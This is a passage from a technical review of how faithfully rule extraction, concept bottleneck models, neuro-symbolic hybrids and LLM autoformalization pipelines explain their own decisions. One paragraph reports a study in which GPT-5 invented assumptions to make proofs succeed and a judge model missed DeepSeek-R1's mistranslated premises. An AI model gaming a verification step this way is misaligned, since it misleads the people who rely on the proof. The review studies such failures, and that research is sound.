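It can also be unclear which network the rules are supposed to match. Cavalcante and Rocha's method works only on networks whose scores are weighted sums. They plan to apply it to more complicated networks by first training a simple network to imitate the complicated one, and they acknowledge that this adds a further approximation. If the simple network agreed with the original in 95 per cent of cases and the rules agreed with the simple one in 92 per cent, the rules might match the original in as few as 87 per cent. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which turns networks into rules for small devices, includes a two-stage test on telescope data, with a compressed network trained to imitate a larger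 one. It reports a fidelity of 91.8 per cent to "the underlying network", which could mean either one. When one network is trained to imitate another, readers need to know how often the rules agree with the network that people will use.

Even a well-measured fidelity can go out of date. Stan and colleagues warn practitioners about "surrogate drift". If developers retrain the network and keep the old rules, the published figure still describes the network as it was before retraining.

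### Size as a stand-in for comprehensibility

Craven and Shavlik wrote that the comprehensibility of a decision tree is "problematic to measure", so they measured its size instead. Measuring size is still normal practice. *CORTEX* (2025), an extraction method, reports an average of 12 rules with four conditions each for a credit dataset, and describes the two counts as measures of syntactic simplicity. Authors often give a tree's depth, the largest number of tests between the top and an answer. Agiollo and Omicini complain that almost all measures of explanation quality cover properties that a computer can count, such as length and coverage, and that practically none cover the human side. Experiments are needed to show whether people find shorter rules easier to understand.

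Even a simple count of size depends on the unit. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from data. TREPAN's trees had fewer tests on all four datasets, averaging 11.8 against 17.5 on heart disease. But when Craven and Shavlik counted the symbols inside the tests, C4.5 had the smaller trees on three of the four, with 17.5 symbols against 20.8 on heart disease. The two counts differ because TREPAN uses tests of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which count as one test but n symbols. Craven and Shavlik concluded that the two kinds of tree were about equally comprehensible, which seems fair, but reporting only the number of tests would have made TREPAN's trees look simpler.

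The difference can be far larger. "At least 5 of these 10 conditions hold" is one test with ten symbols. Writing it with only "and" and "or" would take 252 rules of five conditions each, one for every way of choosing five conditions from ten. The two versions mean the same thing, but most people would surely prefer the short one.

The same thing happens between the two standard ways of writing logical formulas. Disjunctive normal form is a list of alternatives, each of which is a group of conditions joined by "and". Conjunctive normal form is a list of requirements, each of which is a group joined by "or". The formula

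(a and b) or (c and d)

is already in the first form, with two alternatives. In the second form it becomes

(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d).

Each requirement takes one condition from each pair. With n pairs, the first form has n alternatives, but the second has 2ⁿ requirements because each pair offers two choices. Ten pairs therefore give 10 alternatives or 1,024 requirements, which contain 20 and 10,240 individual conditions respectively. The comparison reverses for a formula such as (a or b) and (c or d), so neither form is shorter in general, and comparing the sizes of two rule sets requires knowing which form each one uses.

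Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, compare their method with an earlier one called Concept Rule Sets. They made both methods produce lists of alternatives, trained each ten times on seven datasets, and averaged the number of alternatives. The older method had fewer alternatives on five of the datasets, but on the other two it averaged 118.8 and 73.7, against 14.3 and 30.6 for the new method. Across all seven datasets, the older method averages about 33 alternatives and the new one about 15. Which method is more compact therefore depends on whether one counts datasets or averages over them. The paper gives the figures for every dataset, so readers can make either comparison.

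Before counting, they also deleted redundant alternatives and any that no training example had satisfied. Deleting the redundant ones doesn't change the formula's answers. Deleting the unsatisfied ones doesn't change its answers on the training data, but the shortened formula could disagree with the system on an unusual new case to which a deleted alternative would have applied. Authors who prune should therefore calculate fidelity on the pruned rules they publish.

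Counting conditions also ignores their content. "The applicant missed a payment" and "this word belongs to the minimal set that guarantees the network's answer" each count as one condition. Anyone can check the first in the bank's records, but they would have to run an algorithm on the network's weights to check the second.

### The trade-off between fidelity and size

"Approve everyone" is about as short as a rule set can be. At the other extreme, a list with one rule for each of the 1,000 applications would match the network perfectly on those applications but explain nothing. Extraction algorithms search for a rule set between these extremes, and for any one algorithm, adding rules usually brings smaller and smaller gains in fidelity. Craven and Shavlik noted that some networks may need very large trees for a close match, and let users choose the size limit.

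Which cases lose out at a given size depends on how the algorithm spends its rules. TREPAN always extends the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the agreement with the network on those cases. Suppose half of all applicants arrive at one branch and the tree disagrees with the network about 5 per cent of them. The value is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Another branch receives only 2 per cent of applicants, but the tree is wrong about every one, which gives 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. TREPAN works on the first branch. This is a sensible way to raise overall fidelity with few tests, but if the tree reaches its limit soon afterwards, the published version will misdescribe the entire smaller group.

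The trade-off applies less strictly between methods, because one method may be better on both fidelity and size. Cavalcante and Rocha compared their method with LogicXGNN, another algorithm that extracts rules from networks of this type, and limited both trees to a depth of 12. The table shows their results on three collections of scientific papers.

| Collection | Cavalcante and Rocha: fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | LogicXGNN: fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
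|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 8.05 | 78.6% | 318 | 9.41 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 9.49 | 76.6% | 445 | 9.64 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 4.21 | 69.7% | 153 | 7.62 |

The new method has higher fidelity and fewer, shorter rules on all three collections. The PubMed row warrants some caution because the network's reported accuracy there is also 99.9 per cent, compared with 74.4 and 61.7 per cent on the other two.

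A more general problem with the comparison is that the tests in Cavalcante and Rocha's tree already contain information about the answer the tree is supposed to predict. The tests use a paper's minimal set, which consists of the words that secure the topic the network chose. LogicXGNN's tests are based on the network's input features and do not seem to have this advantage, which may explain some of the gap in fidelity. The tree's rules are also less useful than they look, because nobody can apply them to a new paper without first running the network.

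Even the better rule set is long, with 77 rules on Cora and about eight conditions per rule, or roughly 620 conditions in all. Cavalcante and Rocha concede that reading the full lists for these collections is unrealistic, and report the share of papers covered by the ten most widely applicable rules. On Cora, this is 79.8 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for LogicXGNN. The figure is useful to someone who will read only ten rules, but it would be more useful together with the fidelity of those ten.

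The minimal sets for individual papers, which come with a proof that the listed words determine the network's answer, are even longer. On Cora, half of them contain 32 words or more, and the longest has 2,426. The rules have about eight conditions on average but no such proof, so a paper can satisfy all the conditions of a rule and still get a different topic from the network.

A single result, such as 90.7 per cent fidelity with 77 rules, is one point on the curve of fidelity against number of rules. A reader who has time for only ten rules needs to know the fidelity of ten rules, and if a method grows its tree step by step, the author can calculate this with little extra work.

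### Building the network so that the rules match

Some researchers try to avoid the trade-off by designing the network for extraction from the start. An influential example from 2022 is *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, by Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues. Their network takes concepts as inputs and learns a score for each concept's relevance to each answer. During training, a penalty on entropy, which here measures how evenly the scores are spread, pushes the network to rely on a few concepts. An algorithm then keeps the relevant concepts, rounds their values to true or false, and collects the combinations that lead to each answer into a formula. Training keeps the formulas short, but rounding can still make a formula disagree with the network, so Barbiero and colleagues measured fidelity as well as the formulas' accuracy and length.

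*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) aims for rules that match the network exactly. It argues that earlier extraction methods always lose some fidelity because they approximate a continuous model with a symbolic rule. For its own networks, the extracted formula is exact if all the units meet a certain mathematical condition, and otherwise approximate with a measurable error.

Bizzaro and Daniele's Logic of Hypotheses reaches an exact match in a different way. Their system starts from a formula with open choices, such as "a or b, whichever fits the data better", and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each option. After training, the option with a weight above 0.5 becomes part of the final rule. This rounding can make the rule disagree with the trained system. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and for some input a has the value 0.7 and b the value 0. A common way to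 compute "and" is to multiply, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a and 0 for b. The result is below 0.5, so the system answers "false". But the extracted rule is "a", and 0.7 rounds to "true", so the rule answers "true".

Bizzaro and Daniele compute "and" as the smaller of two values and "or" as the larger. The smaller of 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.6, the smaller of 0.4 and 0 is 0, and the larger of these results is 0.6, so the system now answers "true", as the rule does. A theorem guarantees this agreement for every input at any point in training, so fidelity is 100 per cent and doesn't need to be measured.

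Logic of Hypotheses instead loses accuracy relative to ordinary neural networks. Bizzaro and Daniele measure accuracy with macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each answer and then averages over the answers, so a rule like "approve everyone" scores low. On 12 datasets, ordinary neural networks averaged 0.89 and Logic of Hypotheses 0.85. The gap was largest on tasks with many possible answers, such as a letter-recognition task with 26, where the scores were 0.93 and 0.77. The network behind Concept Rule Sets averaged 0.87, but the rules extracted from it averaged only 0.84.

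An exact match between rule and network also does not establish what the rule's inputs represent. Bizzaro and Daniele examined this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which each square is a photograph of a handwritten digit, with 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank. The system receives nine images and is trained only on whether X has won. Part of it is a network with three outputs per image, and the training does not determine what each output should represent.

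After training, the researchers named each output based on its average value over all images of each digit. An output that averaged above 0.5 only for zeros got the name "X", and one that did so for zeros and twos got the name "not O". They then put these names into the learned formula and scored it separately from the complete system. They trained each method 30 times from different random starting points.

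The separate scores were necessary because Differentiable Logic Networks, a rival system built from logic gates, scored 0.96 as a complete system, but its extracted formulas averaged 0.37, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer (0.39). Logic of Hypotheses scored 0.97 as a complete system and 0.99 for its formulas when it had to produce a list of alternatives, probably because the named symbols contain no misread digits. Bizzaro and Daniele say the rules were recovered "with high fidelity", but these scores measure accuracy, since they compare the formulas with the correct answers.

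In 4 of the 30 runs, the system found the perfect formula, with one alternative for each of the eight lines that win the game. The other 26 runs ended with different formulas. The scores hardly varied, so the runs were consistent by the 1995 survey's criterion, which compares classifications and does not require the rules to be the same. Two runs can therefore meet the criterion and still give a reader different reasons for the same answer.

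When the system had to produce a list of requirements instead, its best formula had about two dozen requirements and scored 0.999, while the best such formula from Concept Rule Sets had ten and scored 0.984. Eight of those ten each rule out one of O's winning lines, so the formula nearly amounts to "O has not won". On a finished board, this gives the same answer as "X has won" except after a draw, and draws are rare in the dataset.

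## Interventions that test whether decisions pass through the symbols

"X has won" and "O has not won" agree on nearly every finished tic-tac-toe board, so counting how often a system agrees with one of these formulas can't show which of them it computes, if either. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the system by changing a symbol, removing a rule or replacing part of its internal state, and then compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

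### Why people's ratings measure something else

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations, though easier to collect, measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because raters can only compare an explanation with their own idea of a good reason. Nobody can write an answer key of correct explanations either. The problem is most obvious when the model is wrong. If a car stops for a red balloon, the faithful explanation will sound odd, and raters will probably mark it down. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction.

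Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for assessing faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input, rather than as all or nothing. One counterexample is enough to show that an explanation is not perfectly faithful, and almost all explanations will fail somewhere because they simplify. Interventions suit this approach well because a tester can repeat them on many inputs and report how often the system did what the explanation predicted.

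### Changing a concept

The tester first uses the rule to work out what the output should be after a change, then makes the change and runs the system. Setting "red light" to 0 in the DeepProbLog car, as in the earlier example, is one such test. The tester also needs to try changes that should not affect the output. If "pedestrian" is 1, the car should stop whatever the value of "red light". If the car then drives on when "red light" is set to 0, it is not following the rule, even if it passed the easier tests.

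The test adds little for the DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss cars, because their designs already determine the result. It is more informative when a trained network combines the concepts into an answer, or when the network has a second route to the output that bypasses them. Much of the evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, in which one network predicts named concepts and a second trained stage predicts the answer from them. These models have no written rules, but Marra and colleagues compare the symbols in many hybrids to such a bottleneck, so the same faults can occur in those hybrids.

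When there is no written rule to predict the output, researchers usually replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and check whether the answers improve. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes intervenability, the property of improving under such corrections, as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. It does not quite test faithfulness, because it compares the output with the right answer rather than with the explanation. A system that faithfully applies a bad rule can get worse when researchers correct its concepts, if its concept errors had been offsetting the error in the rule.

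### Removing a rule or a symbol

To test an explanation of a decision about text, researchers delete the words that the explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes. They can also keep only those words and check whether the decision stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these tests for inputs, but the idea also applies to rules.

Suppose the DeepProbLog car gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "red light" 0.1, so that "stop" gets 0.91. If an engineer deletes the pedestrian half of the rule, "stop" falls to 0.1 and the car drives on, so this decision depended on that half. If both concepts have probability 0.9, "stop" starts at 0.99, and deleting either half still leaves it at 0.9. The car still stops because the remaining half is sufficient, so the unchanged action doesn't show that the deleted half played no part. The engineer has to delete each half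 separately, and then both together, to see this.

The Semantic Loss car has no rule left to delete after training, so the engineer would have to train a second car without the rule and compare the two. That would measure what the rule contributed to training, but it would not explain why the car stopped on any particular occasion.

Retraining can show that a model doesn't need its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one. The models were trained to name the species in CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Removing up to 90 per cent of the labelled concepts before training left their accuracy essentially unchanged. The lists must therefore contain a good deal of information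 about the species that has little to do with the concepts they are named after.

### Swapping internal states between two inputs

Some networks, such as the one in the car whose stopping rule was extracted afterwards, have no labelled concepts to change. Interchange interventions, a method associated with Geiger and colleagues, directly test whether anything inside the car's network corresponds to "red light".

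The tester picks a group of units that might represent "red light", runs the network on an image showing a red light, and records those units' values. The tester then runs the network on an image of an empty junction with a green light, replacing the units' values with the recorded ones. In the symbolic model, the equivalent swap sets "red light" to true and leaves "pedestrian" false, so the rule predicts "stop". If the network's action also changes to "stop", the pair of images counts as a match.

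In another pair, both images might show a green light, with a pedestrian in the first and an empty junction in the second. The swap should change nothing, since "red light" is false in both. If the car drives on, the units also held information about the pedestrian. The score is the share of pairs in which the network and the rule agree after the swap.

This test can expose the brake-light car if the images are chosen well. If the second image shows a red light on an empty road, the swapped units carry "no brake lights", so the car drives on while the rule predicts a stop. But if every image with a red light also contains a braking car, the network could pass. A tester who tries thousands of groups of units will find some that match by luck, and should confirm the best one on new pairs of images.

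*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) connects interpretability to causal abstraction, the theory behind this test. Roughly, a simple model is a correct abstraction of a complicated one if matching interventions have matching effects in both. This is a much stronger requirement than fidelity, which compares the two models only without interventions.

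### How a value of 0.6 can mean something different from 0.9

People read a concept as true or false, but a network usually passes on a number, which can contain information that the concept's name doesn't convey. Suppose a driving system is tested on 200 images of junctions. In 100 of them, there is no red light and the car should go. The other 100 show a red light and the car should stop, except in 50 where a green arrow allows it to turn. The system has no concept for the arrow.

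Training rewards correct actions, so the network may learn to give "red light" a value of 0.1 when there is no red light, 0.9 for a red light alone and 0.6 for a red light with an arrow. The second stage learns to stop only if the value is above 0.75, which makes all 200 actions correct. The screen rounds the value to true or false, so it also shows every red light correctly. But the car stops in only half of the images marked "red light: true", and nothing on the screen explains why it drives on in the others. Someone who knew only the true-or-false values could get at most 150 of the 200 actions right.

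The problem appears when an engineer corrects the concept by replacing each value with the correct one, 1 or 0. The car then stops at every red light, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent. Rounding the values before they reach the second stage has the same effect.

A fixed rule narrows this channel but doesn't always close it. Suppose a car controlled by DeepProbLog goes if "green light" and "road clear" are both true, and "road clear" has a probability of 0.8. Lowering the probability of "green light" from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the probability of "go" from 0.72 to 0.48, so the car stops instead of going, although both concepts would still round to "true".

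Marconato, Passerini and Teso treat leakage as a failure to keep concepts separate and discuss a measure that suits simulated data. The tester holds one feature of the scene fixed, changes the others and records how far the value of the corresponding concept moves. If adding a green arrow to a scene with a red light moves the value of "red light" from 0.9 to 0.6, that value depends on more than the light.

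### The first demonstrations

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concepts are absent from every image. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", using only images that contained neither digit. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the two concept probabilities. Since both concepts were false for every image, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

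The first network had never been trained on the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward it for encoding the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the probability of a concept such as "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". The probability therefore contains information about the image's general shape, which the second network can use.

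In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the concept model had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts had an AUC of 0.875, meaning it had an 87.5% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The concept model's AUC was 0.999, so its values for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

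*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding fixed the problem on artificial data whose concepts were useless by design. Accuracy was high with the original numbers and fell to about 50 per cent with rounded ones. Mahinpei and colleagues were less confident in rounding, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless true-or-false concepts can together reveal more about an image than one might expect, much as a series of yes-or-no questions can narrow down a location.

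### Measuring leakage

Leakage can occur without lowering a model's accuracy, so it may not show up in ordinary test results. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the answer, and another on the model's predicted values for the same concepts. If the second classifier does better, the predicted values contain information about the answer that the true values lack.

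Parisini and colleagues measure the extra information directly. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

Here cᵢ is the true value of the concept, ĉᵢ is the model's value and y is the correct answer. H(y) is the entropy of the answer, which is its uncertainty before the concept is known, and I is mutual information, which is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. In the green arrow example, the entropy is 0.81 bits. The true value of "red light" removes 0.31 bits and the network's value removes all 0.81, so the score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. A second score measures interconcept leakage with the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

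Researchers compared pairs of models that looked almost identical to show that accuracy is a poor guide. In one pair, trained on simple three-dimensional shapes, both models were essentially perfect at predicting the concepts and the answer. But when the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model lost nothing, while the other scored 67 percentage points below what its second stage could have achieved if trained on true concepts. The lower-scoring model had been trained with less weight on getting the concepts right.

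Across eight datasets or dataset variants, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older leakage measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new score is clearly better, but its correlation was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, one of only two real-world datasets. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the loss, so the score can't replace the intervention.

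Parisini and colleagues also studied what causes leakage. Removing relevant concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, as the arrow example would suggest. Using a second stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. The second result matters to anyone who chooses a simple second stage so that people can read it. If the correct answer depends on the concepts in a complicated way, training can push that complexity into the concept values, where readers can't see it.

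A model can pass a test for leakage and still fail a test of whether its decisions pass through the symbols. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.10 for a concept embedding model and 0.11 for a probabilistic variant, each from one training run. A fourth design, based on energy functions, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information.

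### Whether leakage is always a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because real sets of concepts are rarely complete. The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values that can encode anything. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, while a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections also improved the first model's accuracy more.

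Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about the same as two leak-free models trained from different random starting points (4.5). On these measures the leaky model is no less interpretable, and the paper argues that the claim that leaky models are less interpretable can't be tested until someone defines "interpretable".

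That complaint is fair, but faithfulness is a clear enough standard, and the leaky model does poorly on it. Much of its 26-percentage-point advantage must come from the unnamed values, which an explanation in terms of the 22 concepts leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. Such a model can't fully explain what makes a bird a particular species, but its concepts do determine its own output, including its mistakes. The leaky model makes better decisions but explains them only partially, which will be worthwhile for many users as long as they know the explanation is partial.

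### Corrections that make the answer worse

Most users would correct only two or three concepts. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correcting only some of the concepts. They trained bird classifiers on 80 sets of 50 concepts, and for each set corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Some of the models were trained with a penalty, which Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, for errors made after all the concepts have been corrected.

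With that penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the sequences, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. This figure counts any deterioration, however small, and the damage at the typical worst point was only about a quarter of what full correction did to models without the penalty. A further penalty on every harmful step reduced the share to 51.4 per cent and made the remaining harm much smaller.

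Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction can put the model into a state that never occurred in training. If a car's first stage outputs "green light" and an engineer sets "red light" to true without setting "green light" to false, the second stage receives both as true. Its output is then weak evidence of how it handles real junctions. The second stage can fail on such an input even if the concepts don't leak, so a bad result after a partial correction doesn't prove leakage. Interchange interventions have a similar weakness, since they combine parts of two images that may never occur together.

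An improvement after a correction can also mislead. Concept embedding models generate two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "true" and one for "false", and a correction selects one of them. Developers often simulate corrections during training, so a network that has already recognised the bird can learn to put the species into whichever list a truthful correction would select. The correction then improves the answer by revealing the species. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this in two of five datasets, one of which was the bird dataset.

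Espinosa Zarlenga trained an otherwise ordinary network to respond well to corrections by setting 22 of its internal units to the true concept values during part of its training. Without corrections, those units tracked the concepts only moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.94 for the leaky bird classifier. The network had learned to use corrections, but this doesn't show that its uncorrected decisions used the same concepts in the same way.

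Different tests can therefore rank the same models differently. Concept embedding models may respond well to corrections and still leak heavily. The Oracle Impurity Score indicates considerable leakage in models that round their concepts, even though Parisini and colleagues consider such models free of leakage by definition. An author who reports only one of these tests may be able to choose one that the system passes. A claim that decisions pass through the symbols needs at least an intervention on the concepts and a separate check for leakage.

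### When a language model writes the logic

In a newer kind of hybrid, a large language model translates a question into logical formulas, and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. The solver's trace is exact and anyone can verify it, but it only proves that the answer follows from the formulas, which may not match the meaning of the original question.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. Suppose the first meaning is intended. Then the text doesn't establish whether two of the students, Ana and Ben, read the same book. But if the language model translates the sentence with the second meaning, the solver will produce a valid proof that they did. *FOL-Proof* concludes that adding a solver moves the possibility of error to the translation instead of removing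 it.

The usual measures don't isolate errors in translating text into formulas. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes two: the share of translations that the solver can run and the share that lead to the right answer. A wrong translation can still lead to the right answer, so someone has to compare the formulas with the text.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of a language model's written proofs about computer programs into logic. The researchers inspected a sample by hand and judged 83.3 per cent of the translations correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, all the steps of a ten-step proof would be translated correctly about 16 per cent of the time.

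*Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Reviewers classed 132 of 145 rejected translations from seven systems as real translation errors. Many were blatant, such as statements that are true whatever the original said, or assumptions that make the statement empty. A valid proof of such a statement would not prove the original. The review covered only rejected translations, so it doesn't give the overall error rate.

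A language model might also distort the translation to make a proof succeed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested this and found it rare when one model wrote the translation and the proof together, even under conditions meant to provoke it. When the two steps were separate, GPT-5 invented assumptions during the proof step. Comparing the two stages can reveal this. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises during the translation step, and a second language model acting as judge did not detect the errors.

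Another useful check is whether the solver ran. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, language models translated texts into logic and then gave the verdict themselves in place of a solver. Their verdicts differed from those of the solver Z3, which more often found that the formulas did not settle the question.

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) notes that earlier results conflict and finds that several conversational models translate single sentences into logic well. Legal codes and long proofs are probably harder to translate, because their meaning depends on definitions and assumptions spread over many sentences.

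Hand-checking is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic tests. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning, by a separate measure, as rules that passed. The test picks up real differences, but it can miss a mistake in the first translation. If the model turns "every student read a book" into a formula that means every student read the same book, an accurate translation back into English will keep the mistake, the second formula will match the first, and the rule will pass.

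## Tests of whether the symbols mean what their names say

A round trip through English can miss a mistranslation because it doesn't compare the formula with what the sentence's writer meant. Interventions on concepts have a similar weakness. If an engineer sets "red light" to 0 and the car drives on as the rule predicts, the decision depends on that symbol. But the result would be the same whether the network switches the symbol on for red lights, for pedestrians or for both, so testers also have to compare the symbol's values with what is actually on the street.

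### Correct decisions from false symbols

A car that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops correctly, but its explanation is false. This reasoning shortcut becomes dangerous when developers reuse the network with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues describe an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, as long as nobody is on the road. If a man is on a crossing, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives at him. This happens even though the new rule is correct and the network caused no wrong decisions under the old one. Formal verification has the same problem. Engineers might prove that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof is no help if the network never sets that symbol to true.

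In an even simpler case from Marra and colleagues, a network reads three images of handwritten digits and is trained only to make its labels for the first two add up to its label for the third. A network that calls every image 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

If the training images cover every such sum, this is the only shortcut that gives each digit a fixed reading. Let f(d) be the network's reading of the digit d. The rule requires f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b), so f(0) must be 0, and each step up to the next digit adds f(1). That makes f(9) equal to 9 × f(1). Since no reading can exceed 9, f(1) is either 1, which gives the correct readings, or 0, which gives all zeros. The number of shortcuts is a poor measure of the risk, because this task has only one, yet it discards all the information in the images and a network can probably learn it very easily.

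The usual version of the task supplies the correct sum as a number. If the same network reads each image separately, it has to read a 7 as 7 because two images of a 7 must add up to 14, and the same is true of every other digit.

### Counting the possible shortcuts

Researchers had noticed such failures by 2018. In 2023, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, by Marconato, Teso and colleagues, analyzed them formally. It includes a theorem on the number of shortcuts, which Marconato and colleagues restate in their later overview.

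The theorem treats a trained network as a mapping from the true combination of facts to the combination it reports. If M combinations lead to the same output, the network can map each of them to any of the M without changing the output, which gives M^M possibilities. The product of these numbers over all outputs is the number of mappings that keep every output correct. One of these is the intended mapping, and the rest are shortcuts. The count assumes that the image determines the facts, the facts determine the output, every combination occurs in training, and the network can learn any mapping.

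The rule "stop if red light or pedestrian" illustrates the theorem, though the count here is not a published figure. There are four true combinations: neither, a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both. Only "neither" means go, so the network must predict it correctly. Each of the other three means stop, so the network can predict any of those three in its place. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings with correct outputs, of which 26 are shortcuts.

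The number of mappings grows quickly with more concepts. Suppose the car also has a "green light" concept and goes only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations now mean stop, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings. Gaps in the training data add more mappings. If no training image in the two-concept task shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can output any of the four combinations for that case, and the 27 mappings become 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Some of these 36 would make the car drive on when both are present.

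However, only the intended mapping remains if each concept is computed only from its own fact, for example by one network that receives only the traffic light and another that receives only the crossing. Each network has four possible mappings, which gives 16 combinations. When there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, both networks must output "false", or the car would stop. When there is only a red light, the second network still outputs "false", so the first must output "true". By the same argument, the second must output "true" when there is only a pedestrian.

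Separate processing is harder to arrange for images of real streets, because someone has to mark the relevant parts of each image or use a detector that makes its own mistakes. How much it helps also depends on the rule. For "exactly one of these two bits is 1", Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts with joint processing and one with separate processing. In the remaining shortcut, the model reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

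These counts depend on the rule and the data but not on the type of hybrid. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss all have the same deterministic shortcuts, so switching from one to another does not remove any. If the count is zero, theory guarantees for DeepProbLog and similar systems that a network which fits the outputs perfectly, given unlimited data, has learned the intended concepts, even if nobody labelled them.

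Counting the possible readings by hand is error-prone even in tiny cases. Suppose a network learns from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read the first pair in ten ways and the second in six, so 60 readings fit. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on the products as well. This leaves four readings, not one as they state, because swapping 4 with 5 or 3 with 2 changes neither the sum nor the product. Their other suggestion, adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leaves only the intended reading.

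### Checking the rules by computer

For two yes-or-no concepts there are 256 possible mappings, including those that give wrong outputs. For three there are almost 17 million, and for four about 18 quintillion, too many for a program to list. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a benchmark suite that contains tasks prone to shortcuts and a program, countrss, that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. Countrss writes the conditions on a valid mapping as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, it assumes a form of separate processing, so the estimate may miss shortcuts in a network that processes the whole image at once.

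*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One wrong mapping that satisfies the rules is enough to show that a shortcut exists. To show that there is none, a program has to exclude every alternative mapping, and no known method can do this quickly for all sets of rules. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest repair are also hard in the worst case. These results do not make every practical task infeasible, and Takemura and colleagues tested their search program on eight benchmark domains.

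One of their examples has four network outputs that must stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy this. Labelling the second output as 1 fixes the third as 2 and leaves the first and last free to swap, so two assignments remain. (The paper gives four, which is the number if outputs may share a digit.)

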